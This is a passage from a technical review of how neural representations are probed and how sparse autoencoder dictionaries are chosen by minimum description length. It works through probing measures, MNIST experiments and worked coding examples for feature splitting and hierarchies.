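The excess description length of Donoway and colleagues avoids choosing a tolerance by subtracting the held-out loss that the final model actually reached. If L* is the best loss the model class can achieve, then for *n* labels

excess = (online code length − n L*) − n (held-out loss − L*)

The first bracket is a finite-data form of the surplus. The second bracket subtracts a penalty for not reaching the best loss, so the excess can't be larger than the surplus. L* cancels out, so a researcher can compute the excess from ordinary training records.

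But the excess would be a poor score for ranking representations. In the example, X has an excess of 100 bits at both 1,000 and 20,000 labels. Y has an excess of zero at 1,000 labels, because its probe is still predicting at chance, and 1,000 bits at 20,000. A low excess can mean either that there was little to learn or that the probe failed to learn it. Donoway and colleagues also stress that the excess depends on the training algorithm. For instance, a high learning rate may lower the final loss but make the early predictions worse.

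Whitney and colleagues acknowledge the same dependence in their own measures. They suggest that benchmarks fix a standard probe, or that later work combine several.

### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for a suitably simple probe. Researchers say they want to know how much information a representation holds about a linguistic property, and the natural measure of that is the mutual information I(T; R) between the property T and the representation R. A probe *q* gives a lower bound on it:

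I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (expected loss of *q*)

The gap is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of the property and the probe's predictions. A more accurate probe narrows the gap, so the researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex. In this view, Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe might have "just learned the task" rests on a false distinction, because a probe can learn the task from a representation only if the representation contains the needed information.

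They also see nothing wrong with memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language, as when a child learns words. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, and selectivity penalises probes that build one well. As a baseline, they prefer to change the representation rather than the labels, for example by replacing each activation with a vector that depends only on the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent if the control is random.

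Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that probing with perfect probes would reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence can add information about its syntax, so the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, hold no more of this information than the sentence does. They also hold no less if BERT never gives two words in context exactly the same vector, which is a mild assumption, because the sentence can then in principle be recovered from the activations. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept all its inputs distinct, so all such representations would tie under perfect probes.

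Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which builds one fixed vector per word from the vectors of its fragments, in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages, by at most 8.8 per cent of the tags' total entropy. In Turkish the estimate was 4.2 per cent lower for BERT. The true mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because BERT's vectors also determine the word. The probes had missed some of the information in BERT's vectors, so the estimates depended on how hard the information was to extract as well as how much there was. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and ask for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

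### Usable information

One was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but to an ordinary reader it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of models that the observer can use:

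I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected loss that a model in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is the amount of variance in Y that the predictions explain. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality no longer makes every representation tie.

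The ranking of two representations can then depend on the probe family V. Let representation A consist of two random signs, and let the label be 1 when they match. Let representation B be a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. A has 0 bits of usable information for a linear probe, because neither sign alone predicts the label and taking a weighted sum doesn't help, while B has 0.53 bits. For a probe with a hidden layer, A has 1 bit and B still has 0.53. Each ranking is correct for its own probe family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a property in a highly non-linear form.

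Usable information depends on the probe family V but not on the amount of data, because it assumes the observer has already found the best model in V. Pimentel and Cotterell consider this a defect. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, is the loss of a predictor that doesn't use the representation minus the loss of one that does, after both have trained on the same *N* examples. As *N* grows, it approaches the usable information, or the full mutual information if V contains the true distribution.

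The measured information that a representation gives about the labels can be negative. When probes were trained on only a few examples to label grammatical dependencies in English, those using BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa did worse than a predictor that used only the label frequencies, because they overfitted the long vectors. FastText helped even with little data. With more data, ALBERT gave the most information, so the ranking changed with sample size.

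### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) reject judging representations by probe accuracy alone or by probe simplicity alone. Counting only accuracy makes probing the same as ordinary task-solving, while counting only simplicity usually favours a one-hot encoding, which identifies only the word. They attribute the one-hot encoding's success to easy tasks, because a lookup table of each word's most common tag already labels 86 per cent of English words correctly.

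"Pareto Probing" trains many probes on each representation and plots their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the representation's score is the area under this frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume. A representation scores well if simple probes are accurate on it.

The score needs a measure of complexity, and the paper uses four. Two apply to linear probes. The rank of the weight matrix is the number of independent directions that the probe reads, and the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, measures the size of its weights. The other two work for any probe and measure how much it can memorise, using its accuracy on training data with shuffled labels, or with both labels and words shuffled. The paper argues that these two are preferable because they need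 no prior over weights, which a researcher could choose to favour a particular probe. It acknowledges that the online code does not have this problem.

The table gives the hypervolume for multilingual BERT and then for fastText. "Memorisation" means the version with shuffled labels.

| Language | Parts of speech, nuclear norm | Parts of speech, rank | Parts of speech, memorisation | Dependency labels, memorisation | Full parsing, memorisation |
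|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

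For parts of speech, the best representation often depends on how the probe's complexity is measured. In Basque and Finnish, fastText does best by nuclear norm and BERT does best by rank, although the probes are linear in both cases. One possible reason is that the nuclear norm depends on scale. Doubling every number in a representation halves the weights a probe needs, which halves the nuclear norm but leaves the rank unchanged. Some of the gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the paper gives no error bars, so these may be noise.

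Full parsing separated the representations much better than labelling did. In parsing, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on, whereas in labelling it was given the pair and had to predict only the type of link. BERT led by 0.04 to 0.17 in every language except Marathi, whose treebank (a collection of parsed sentences) is tiny. The paper concludes that researchers should probe with harder tasks. Pimentel and Cotterell later disagreed, arguing that even part-of-speech tagging is hard for a probe with few examples, and that learning curves show the differences between representations.

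### Letting the data choose the probe

A fixed probe can favour one representation over another simply because it suits it better. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, give each representation the probe that suits it best. They treat a representation R and a probe specification P as one model, where P includes an architecture and a prior over its weights. They score the pair by its Bayesian evidence, the probability it gives to all the labels when one averages over the prior:

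p(labels | R, P) = ∫ p(labels | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

The evidence is low for a probe that is too simple, because no setting of its weights gives the labels a high probability, and for one that is too flexible, because it spreads its probability over many possible labellings. A representation's score is its highest evidence over all probe specifications. Taking −log₂ of the evidence gives the exact Bayesian code length that the variational code approximates, so choosing the highest evidence also means choosing the shortest code. Strictly, Alice would also have to tell Bob which specification she had chosen. For the study's three architectures, which had zero, one or two hidden layers, that takes less than two bits, plus a little more for the strength of the regularisation.

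Immer and colleagues applied this to 28 tasks and found that the best probe varied with the task and the representation. For single words and dependency labels, it was rarely linear except on random vectors, where a linear probe that always predicts the most common label is as good as any. Linear probes were always best on two of the four sentence-level tasks, but the real representations scored little better than random ones on those tasks, so the probes may have been ignoring their input. Even a linear probe could be too complex, as on German parts of speech, where one trained on BERT overfitted unless the regularisation was strong enough. A linear probe is therefore not a neutral default, and a good score from one does not necessarily mean that the information is easy to extract.

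Random representations never beat trained ones in these experiments, but the test was easier than Voita and Titov's comparison with an untrained ELMo. The random vectors were either fresh noise for each occurrence of a word or one fixed vector per word type, whereas an untrained network still passes on information about neighbouring words.

### Rankings that survived a change of probe

Four of these studies compared BERT with fastText on the Universal Dependencies treebanks, using different probes and scores. They share an author, Ryan Cotterell, and cover some of the same languages, so they are not independent replications, but they show which rankings depend on the probe.

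BERT kept its advantage on dependency labels across different probes. Pimentel and colleagues found it in all eleven languages using deep probes, though it was never more than about 12 per cent of the labels' entropy. Immer and colleagues found it in every language they tested, using the best probe for each representation. In *Pareto Probing*, BERT won or tied in all five languages, whether probe complexity was measured by nuclear norm, rank or memorisation. When the probes had only a few examples, however, BERT fell behind fastText in English.

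For parts of speech, the ranking held only in some languages. In English, BERT ranked first with the deep probes and on all three Pareto scores in the table. In Turkish, fastText ranked first on each of these and also by Bayesian evidence, though Pimentel and Cotterell found BERT and fastText about equal. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText did well because Turkish builds long words from suffixes, which suits vectors made from word fragments. In Basque, Finnish and Marathi, the top representation changed with the probe or the measure of complexity, so those results don't show which representation is better in general.

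Whitney and colleagues found that ELMo's first layer gave a shorter code for parts of speech than its second with both 461 and 474,838 tags, though the difference was under one per cent with 461. They too used only multi-layer probes for this task, so the order may not hold for linear probes.

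## Choosing a dictionary for handwritten digits by code length

A dictionary, like a probe, can score well just by being large. For a given reconstruction error, a wider dictionary usually has a lower L0, because one specialised direction can replace several general ones. A researcher who looks only at error and sparsity therefore has no reason to stop widening the dictionary until it becomes a lookup table, with one direction for every data point.

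Code length can give a reason to stop adding features to a dictionary. The five invented dictionaries below all have the same error and use 5 bits per coefficient. Naming an active feature takes log₂ D bits, where D is the number of features in the dictionary.

| Width | L0 | Bits for coefficients | Bits for names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40 | 200 | 320 | 520 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
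| 4,096 | 25 | 125 | 300 | 425 |
| 16,384 | 23 | 115 | 322 | 437 |
| 65,536 | 22 | 110 | 352 | 462 |

The dictionary with 4,096 directions has the shortest code, although the widest one has the lowest L0. Beyond 4,096 directions, the longer names add more bits than the drop in L0 saves. Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a similar minimum in code length in SAEs trained on MNIST's handwritten digits.

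### The procedure

Their method has five steps:

1. Fix a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable loss. This can be the squared error or, if the SAE describes a network's activations, the network's own prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. On a small data set, measure the loss on held-out examples.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all meet the tolerance.
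3. Round the coefficients more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance, to find the lowest precision that is good enough.
4. Count how often each learned feature takes each rounded value, including zero, and add up the entropies of all the features.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The total in the fourth step is

H = − Σᵢ Σ_α p_iα log₂ p_iα

where p_iα is the share of inputs on which feature *i* takes the value α. This is a more exact count than L0 × (B + log₂ D), which is only an upper bound. Take a dictionary of 1,000 features with an L0 of 20, in which an active feature takes each of 32 values equally often. The bound is 299 bits per input. If every feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs, the entropies add up to 241 bits. If 20 of the features are active on half of the inputs and the other 980 on about 1 per cent, L0 is still 20 but the total falls to 201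 bits. A feature that is never active adds nothing. The entropy therefore depends on how evenly the data use the dictionary, which neither L0 nor the width records.

A reader of the forum version of the paper asked whether some features need less precision than others. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that the entropy already allows for this to some extent, since a feature that is only on or off takes at most one bit. They used the same rounding for every feature, though. The reader also asked whether one SAE could be better at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected so, at least if the number of bits per coefficient stays the same, but had not tested this rigorously. If so, the choice of dictionary would depend on the tolerance ε, much as Whitney and colleagues' ranking of representations depended on the number of labels.

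### Dots, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs and set the rest to zero. This lets the researcher set the average L0 directly, while individual images may use more or fewer features. They usually trained each SAE for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the error on test images levelled off, and stopped earlier if the SAE began to overfit. They aimed for a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding the coefficients to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001. The error varied by roughly the same amount between SAEs, so they were compared at nearly equal error.

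The narrow dictionaries had a high L0, and their code length grew in proportion to it, which suggests that the coefficients took up most of the bits. Their features were dots and small fragments that could belong to many digits. The densest dictionaries began to resemble principal component analysis, in which nearly every component contributes to every image. The very wide dictionaries had a low L0 but needed many bits to name the active features, and their features looked like whole digits from the data set. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

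The code also began to lengthen at about the width where the number of dead features (those that are never active) started to rise. Dead features are easy to count, so this could be a useful shortcut for choosing the width, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test the link systematically and think it may depend on the data set.

The evidence that the shortest code gives the best features is visual. The paper shows a random sample of features from each of four dictionaries, across five levels of activation frequency, and the strokes look more meaningful than the dots or copied digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the features as "qualitatively more interpretable". Nobody knows how many strokes MNIST contains, so the chosen width can't be checked against a correct answer. Early stopping, used to prevent overfitting, also put the wide dictionaries at a disadvantage by leaving their features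 noisy. The SAEs reconstructed the images themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the procedure finds structure in a network.

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an SAE's features make up an explanation, and that between two equally accurate explanations one should prefer the shorter. They suspect that SAEs compress well because the factors that generated the data are sparse, but they do not guarantee that an SAE's features are those factors.

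### What rules out a lookup table

The procedure counts only the coefficients, on the assumption that the data set is large enough to make the decoder's size negligible. MNIST's 60,000 training images are too few for this. An image has 784 pixels, so at 8 bits per number a dictionary of 1,000 directions takes 6.3 million bits, or 105 bits per training image. In the example with 1,000 equally common features, that would raise the total from 241 bits to 346. Each additional 1,000 directions adds another 105 bits per image. Counting the decoder would therefore favour narrower dictionaries, and might move the minimum to a different dictionary.

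If the code length leaves out the decoder, the lookup table, with one entry for each training image, would have the shortest code on those images. Its summed entropy is only about 17 bits per image, while a dictionary of 1,000 directions needs about 30 bits even with only two active features. The procedure avoids this result by measuring the error on test images, which a table of training images reconstructs less well. Counting the decoder would also avoid it, because the table's decoder takes 376 million bits, as many as the uncompressed training images. In a footnote, Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that they cannot always exclude such solutions, because the outcome depends on the tolerance and the data set.

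The printed length of the lookup table for GPT-2, 13,993 bits, has the same problem. When asked about it on the forum, Ayonrinde and colleagues confirmed that they had multiplied where their formula adds. They pointed out that the SAE's code, at 1,405 bits, is shorter either way.

That is true under the bound, which treats all sequences as equally likely. Real text is much more predictable. If a good language model can encode it at 5 bits per token, naming a 128-token sequence takes about 640 bits, less than half of the SAE's 1,405. An entropy code would shorten the SAE's figure too, so it is unclear which would be shorter. The table is still useless because the number of entries its decoder would need is 602 digits long, but this doesn't show up in a count that leaves out the decoder.

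### Features that make sense one at a time

A short code is not necessarily a readable one. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, which means that explaining a set of active features together amounts to explaining each one separately:

e(z₁ + z₂ + … ) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

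Here *e* is the explanation and each *z* is the contribution of one feature. If the explanation is in words, adding means listing, so "big" and "blue" give "big blue". If the explanation is a reconstructed activation, adding means summing vectors, and an ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder is a weighted sum. Without this requirement, researchers would have to study interactions between features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, too many to study. Independent additivity should also make interventions easier to predict, since the effect of changing one feature does not depend on which others are active.

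The requirement also restricts the code, because the description length of a set of features has to be the sum of their separate lengths. The procedure therefore adds up entropies feature by feature. This sum is at least the joint entropy, which is the length of the best code for all the features together, and it is larger whenever some features help predict others. If two on-off features are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, and always at the same time, coding them separately takes 0.94 bits in total. Coding them jointly takes 0.47, because Bob can infer the second feature from the first. The paper does allow some dependence, using trees where a child feature can be active only when its parent is.

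Non-linear decoders could shorten the code further, but a feature's effect would then depend on the other features. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) gives an idea of how much additivity may lengthen the code. It describes learned compressors for sending a language model's activations from one part of the model to another. For GPT-2, one compressor needed only 150 bits per token at the third split point, compared with 12,288 uncompressed, and the model predicted the next token as well as before. That is about a ninth of the SAE's 1,405 bits. The comparison is loose because the layers differ and the compressor only had to preserve the predictions, not the activations. But a researcher who wanted only a short code would choose this kind of compressor, even though its code wasn't designed to be read feature by feature.

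Independent additivity is also not enough to make features interpretable. The paper states that raw activations satisfy it, since each number contributes separately to the whole, but elsewhere gives them as the standard example of entangled features that nobody can interpret. Independent additivity is a condition on the decoder, and neither it nor the code length measures whether a person can understand a given direction on its own.

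Zhang and Liu (2025), in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, instead locate meaning in combinations of features, so a single feature need not mean anything by itself. They propose an autoencoder in which each coefficient is either zero or between two fixed limits, and they count the distinct sets of features that are active together. As in Ayonrinde and colleagues' third step, they round each coefficient as coarsely as a tolerance on the output allows. They argue that the description is shortest when the data use as few combinations as possible, and that each combination then stands for one class of data. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test which of the two codes gives more useful features.

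### Earlier codes that included the dictionary

Choosing a dictionary by description length is older than SAEs. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), Ramírez and Sapiro applied the idea to small patches of photographs, and counted every part of the message:

total = L(residual) + L(coefficients) + L(dictionary)

The residual is the difference between a patch and the dictionary's reconstruction of it. Alice also sends the residual, so Bob recovers the image exactly and the researcher does not have to choose an error tolerance. A dictionary that reconstructs badly leaves a residual that takes more bits to send.

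Ramírez and Sapiro also found a shorter way to encode which features are active. Sending *k* names one after another takes *k* log₂ D bits, but this wastes bits on their order. They first send the number of active features, which takes log₂ D bits, and then identify the active set among all sets of that size, which takes log₂ of the number of such sets. With this code, the GPT-2 SAE would need about 1,117 bits per token instead of 1,405, with the same features and the same error.

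The precision of the numbers in the dictionary increases with the amount of data, so each number takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits for *n* patches, or about 8 bits for 60,000 inputs. Predicting each pixel of a direction from its neighbours saves some of these bits, because the directions learned from photographs are about as smooth as the photographs.

The total can be calculated for any dictionary, but finding the dictionary that minimises it is hard. Ramírez and Sapiro tried three searches on a photograph of boats that takes 8 bits per pixel uncompressed. The first started with a dictionary of 250 directions learned from other photographs and removed the least used. It stopped at 170 directions and 5.13 bits per pixel. The second started with an empty dictionary, added directions one at a time, and stopped at 34 directions and 5.19 bits. A faster version of the second stopped at 20 directions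 and 5.22 bits. The largest dictionary is more than eight times the size of the smallest, but its code is less than 2 per cent shorter.

The first dictionary is clearly the best by the MDL criterion, since a difference of 0.06 bits per pixel adds up to 6,000 bits over 100,000 pixels. The other two searches stopped too early, but a researcher who had run only one of them would have formed a very different idea of how many features the image has. That did not matter much for Ramírez and Sapiro's purposes, because they treat probability models as tools for coding, not as claims about the true nature of the data. They judged their dictionaries partly by how well they removed noise from photographs, and the dictionaries did nearly as well as an established method that needs careful tuning by hand.

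A better test of whether code length finds the right number of features needs data for which that number is known. Anthropic's interpretability team reported such a test in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They proposed to define features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", hoping that this would settle both what a feature is and how many there are. They generated sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and learned dictionaries with various widths and sparsity penalties. For each dictionary, they sorted the entries of the code and of the dictionary into histograms with 100 bins and added up the information in both.

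The team plotted error against total information, and the curve "bounced" at the width that matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that width gave the best trade-offs between error and information, and their directions were the closest to the true ones. The team wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find, but they presented all this as preliminary. Bricken and colleagues, largely the same people, abandoned the idea after trying it on a language model.

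Ayonrinde and colleagues describe their minimum on MNIST as a similar bounce in non-synthetic data, but it is weaker evidence than the synthetic result. The minimum on synthetic data was informative because it fell at a number the researchers already knew. The invented dictionaries at the start of this section also have a minimum, at 4,096 directions, although no true number of features went into them. A minimum appears whenever widening a dictionary lowers L0 quickly at first and slowly later, which could easily happen with data that have no separate underlying concepts.

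### Training for a short code

The procedure takes a lot of compute because the researcher has to train many SAEs and discard all but one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss instead, but leave this to future work. Later studies have followed up parts of the idea.

*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) and *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) train dictionaries with a loss of three terms: the squared error, the L1 penalty, and the largest absolute coefficient of each direction across the data. In the last term, a direction that is active once adds as much to the loss as one that is active a thousand times at the same strength, so training tends to drop rarely used directions. The 2026 paper interprets the three terms as the code lengths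 of the residual, the coefficients and the dictionary. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the 2025 paper's method needed fewer directions than an ordinary L1 penalty and reconstructed the images better. However, the terms are only proxies for code lengths, and their weights still determine how many directions remain.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the principle to a network's weights instead of its activations. They split the weights into components that add up to the original network, and train the split so that each input needs as few components as possible and each component is simple, with low-rank weight matrices in few layers. The number of active components corresponds to L0, and the rank measures the length of each component's description. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors.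 Checking against known mechanisms is a stricter test than judging strokes by eye, but Braun and colleagues say that challenges remain in scaling the method to realistic models.

Most of the work on language models so far is argument. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which concerns SAEs for rare concepts, compares two training losses by adding up the on-off entropies of the features. Assuming that the features are independent, it derives conditions under which a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples, leads to a shorter code than the usual average. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a forum post from October 2024, uses SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models to show that the usual method can leave several explanations of the same activation, and proposes using MDL to choose among them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also treats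 SAEs as compressed explanations, but measures the rate by L0 and, like Ayonrinde and colleagues, does not count the decoder. The closest successor to the MNIST experiment is *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which studies a vision model and uses a code that includes both the residual and the dictionary.

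## How the coding scheme decides between dictionaries

Two dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well and still have codes of different lengths. Which code is shorter can depend on details of the coding scheme that have little to do with the activations. Two small models by Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with numbers that can all be worked out by hand.

### Two concepts in two or three features

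The first model is about feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues think some splitting is useful, as when a broad feature for mathematical terms is replaced by separate features for quantifiers and category theory. They think other splitting is wasteful, and cite the dozens of features that Bricken and colleagues found for the letter P in different contexts.

Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present or absent. A adds the vector v_A to the activation and B adds v_B, so the activation is 0, v_A, v_B or v_A + v_B. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B, and both are active when both concepts are present. The other has three features, "A only", "B only" and "both", at most one of which is active at a time. The direction of "both" is v_A + v_B. Each dictionary reconstructs all four activations exactly.

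Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the concepts, and let q be the probability that they occur together. Then

L0 with two features = p_A + p_B

L0 with three features = (p_A − q) + (p_B − q) + q = p_A + p_B − q

The split dictionary is sparser if the concepts ever occur together. The L1 penalty used in training also favours it. If v_A and v_B are perpendicular unit vectors, the two-feature dictionary represents "both" with two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2, while the split dictionary uses one coefficient of √2, about 1.41. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, SAEs tested on artificial data with two hidden dimensions learned such combinations.

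Code length does not always favour splitting. An on-off feature with probability *p* of being active takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits per input, so

length with two features = H(p_A) + H(p_B)

length with three features = H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q)

The table sets both probabilities at 0.1. In the middle column the concepts are independent, so q is 0.01. In the last column they usually occur together, and q is 0.08. Each cell gives the two-feature dictionary first and the three-feature dictionary second.

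| Measure | Independent concepts | Concepts that co-occur |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Bits, each feature coded separately | 0.938 / 0.954 | 0.938 / 0.685 |
| Bits, features coded jointly | 0.938 / 0.938 | 0.680 / 0.680 |

With separate coding, the two-feature dictionary has the shorter code if the concepts are independent, and the split dictionary does if they co-occur. At these probabilities, the two codes are equally long when q is about 0.025, a correlation of about 0.16. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that description length gives a concrete rule for when to split. They expect the rule to be stricter in practice, because using an entry for "both" in a dictionary of fixed width leaves one fewer for a new direction that would reduce the error.

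### The same four states

The last row of the table is not in their paper, and it changes what the model shows. The two dictionaries have the same four states under different names. If Bob knows that "A only" is active, he knows that A is present and B is absent, and the reverse is also true. Alice can therefore number the four states and send the number. The length of that code is the joint entropy,

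−Σ p(state) log₂ p(state)

and it is the same for both dictionaries whatever the probabilities are. For the co-occurring concepts the four probabilities are 0.88, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, which gives 0.680 bits.

So the rule for when to split comes entirely from coding each feature separately. The excess of the separate entropies over the joint entropy is the total correlation, which measures how dependent the features are on each other. In the co-occurring case, A and B are strongly dependent, and coding them separately takes 0.258 extra bits, compared with only 0.0055 for the three split features. In the independent case, A and B take no extra bits, while the split features take 0.016 because each one, when active, rules out the other two. Among dictionaries with the same states, the one with the least dependent features therefore has the shortest separate code.

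A joint code that also counts the decoder breaks the tie in favour of two features, because a third feature requires sending another direction, which takes 6,144 bits (768 numbers at 8 bits each). Under separate coding, the split saves 0.253 bits per input in the co-occurring case, so it would need about 24,000 inputs to offset those bits.

The tie depends on each concept being either on or off. If A and B vary in strength independently, a single coefficient on v_A + v_B can't reproduce both strengths. The split dictionary then has a larger error, and the two dictionaries no longer carry the same information.

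### Animals and birds

The second model has a concept that implies another. Every bird is an animal, so an input is a bird, some other animal, or neither. An ordinary SAE, according to Ayonrinde and colleagues, would learn the exclusive features "bird" and "generic animal". They propose a hierarchy instead, in which Alice first sends whether "animal" is active and sends "bird" only if it is. The lengths are

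exclusive features, coded separately = H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B)

hierarchy = H(p_A) + p_A H(p_B / p_A)

where p_A is now the probability of an animal and p_B that of a bird. The hierarchy always has the shorter code, although its L0 is higher. (The paper gives that L0 as p_A plus the probability of a bird given an animal. It should be p_A + p_B.)

The hierarchy's formula is the chain rule for joint entropy, so the parent-first code is a joint code. The comparison therefore changes both the dictionary and the coding scheme. The table separates the two changes, assuming that animals appear in 20 per cent of inputs and birds in 5 per cent.

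| Features | Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic animal, bird | separate | 0.20 | 0.896 |
| Animal, bird | separate | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Generic animal, bird | bird only if "generic animal" is off | 0.20 | 0.884 |
| Animal, bird | bird only if "animal" is on | 0.25 | 0.884 |

If Alice codes the features separately in both dictionaries, the exclusive features have the shorter code. If she uses Bob's knowledge of the first feature to code the second in both, the code lengths are equal. The hierarchical dictionary has the shorter code only if she uses this second method for it alone, and then by just 0.012 bits.

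There is still a practical argument for the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that unless it is built into the encoder and decoder, the dependencies are hard to find when calculating the description length. Sending the hierarchy would take few bits. Naming a parent for each of 25,000 features takes at most 25,000 × 14.6 bits, or about 365,000 bits, a small fraction of the bits needed for the decoder.

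### Naming the active features

Larger dictionaries raise a different problem, which is how Alice tells Bob which features are active. Take two hypothetical SAEs that have the same error and use 7 bits per coefficient. The narrow one has 65 active features out of 25,000, like the GPT-2 dictionary discussed earlier. The wide one has 50 active features out of 1,000,000.

| Code for the active features | Narrow SAE (bits) | Wide SAE (bits) |
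|---|---|---|
| One name after another, log₂ D bits each | 1,405 | 1,347 |
| One number for the whole set, log₂ C(D, L0) bits | 1,102 | 1,132 |
| Separate entropies, all features equally common | 1,107 | 1,137 |

C(D, L0) is the number of ways to choose L0 features out of D. The wide SAE has the shorter code in the first row, and the narrow SAE does in the other two. A list of names also encodes their order, which wastes log₂ 65! ≈ 302 bits for the narrow SAE and log₂ 50! ≈ 214 bits for the wide one. If the number of active features varies between inputs, Alice has to send that number too, which adds about 15 bits for the narrow SAE and 20 for the wide one.

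The last row assumes that every feature is equally common, which is unlikely in a real dictionary. Suppose that, of the wide SAE's 50 active features on an average input, 25 come from a group of 1,000 common features and 25 from the other 999,000. The wide SAE's code then falls from 1,137 bits to 937, well below the narrow SAE's.

Ayonrinde and colleagues told a forum reader that they assumed equally common features only for illustration, but *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the simple formula to measure how far an SAE can compress the messages that AI agents exchange as activations. With 4,096 features, identifying each active feature takes 12 bits, so identifying 16 takes 192 bits per token, not counting their values. Identifying the whole set of 16 with a single number would take 148 bits.

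### What else Alice sends

The published schemes differ in other ways too.

| Work | Cost of the active features | Reconstruction error | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and colleagues | Separate entropies | Within a tolerance | Not counted |
| Ramírez and Sapiro | One number per set, or frequencies learned from earlier patches | Sent as a residual | Counted |
| Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) | One distribution for all coefficients | Plotted against code length | Counted |
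| *Structuring Sparsity* | One number per set | Sent, down to a chosen distortion | Counted, spread over the tokens |
| *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* | L0 | Plotted against L0 | Not counted |

**Precision.** Alice sends 65 coefficients with the narrow SAE and 50 with the wide one, each at *B* bits, so higher precision favours the wide SAE. The wide SAE has the shorter code when *B* is above about 3.1 if she sends a list of feature names, or above about 9 if she sends one number for the whole set. Between those two values, a range that includes the 5 bits used on MNIST and the 7 assumed for GPT-2, which SAE has the shorter code depends on how she names the features.

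Ramírez and Sapiro rounded their coefficients in fixed steps of 16, because smaller steps brought no practical advantage on photographs. They gave small coefficients shorter codewords than large ones. In a typical run, encoding which features were active took more bits than encoding how strongly they were active.

Anthropic set the top bin of its histograms by the largest entry in any of the experiments. This made the bin width, and therefore every dictionary's measured length, depend on which other dictionaries the team had trained. The single shared distribution also does not account for differences in how common the features are. In the two-feature model, the split dictionary takes 1.022 bits for independent concepts and 0.727 for co-occurring ones, while the two-feature dictionary takes 0.938 in both cases. The dictionary with the shorter description in each case is the same as with separate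 entropies, but the margins differ.

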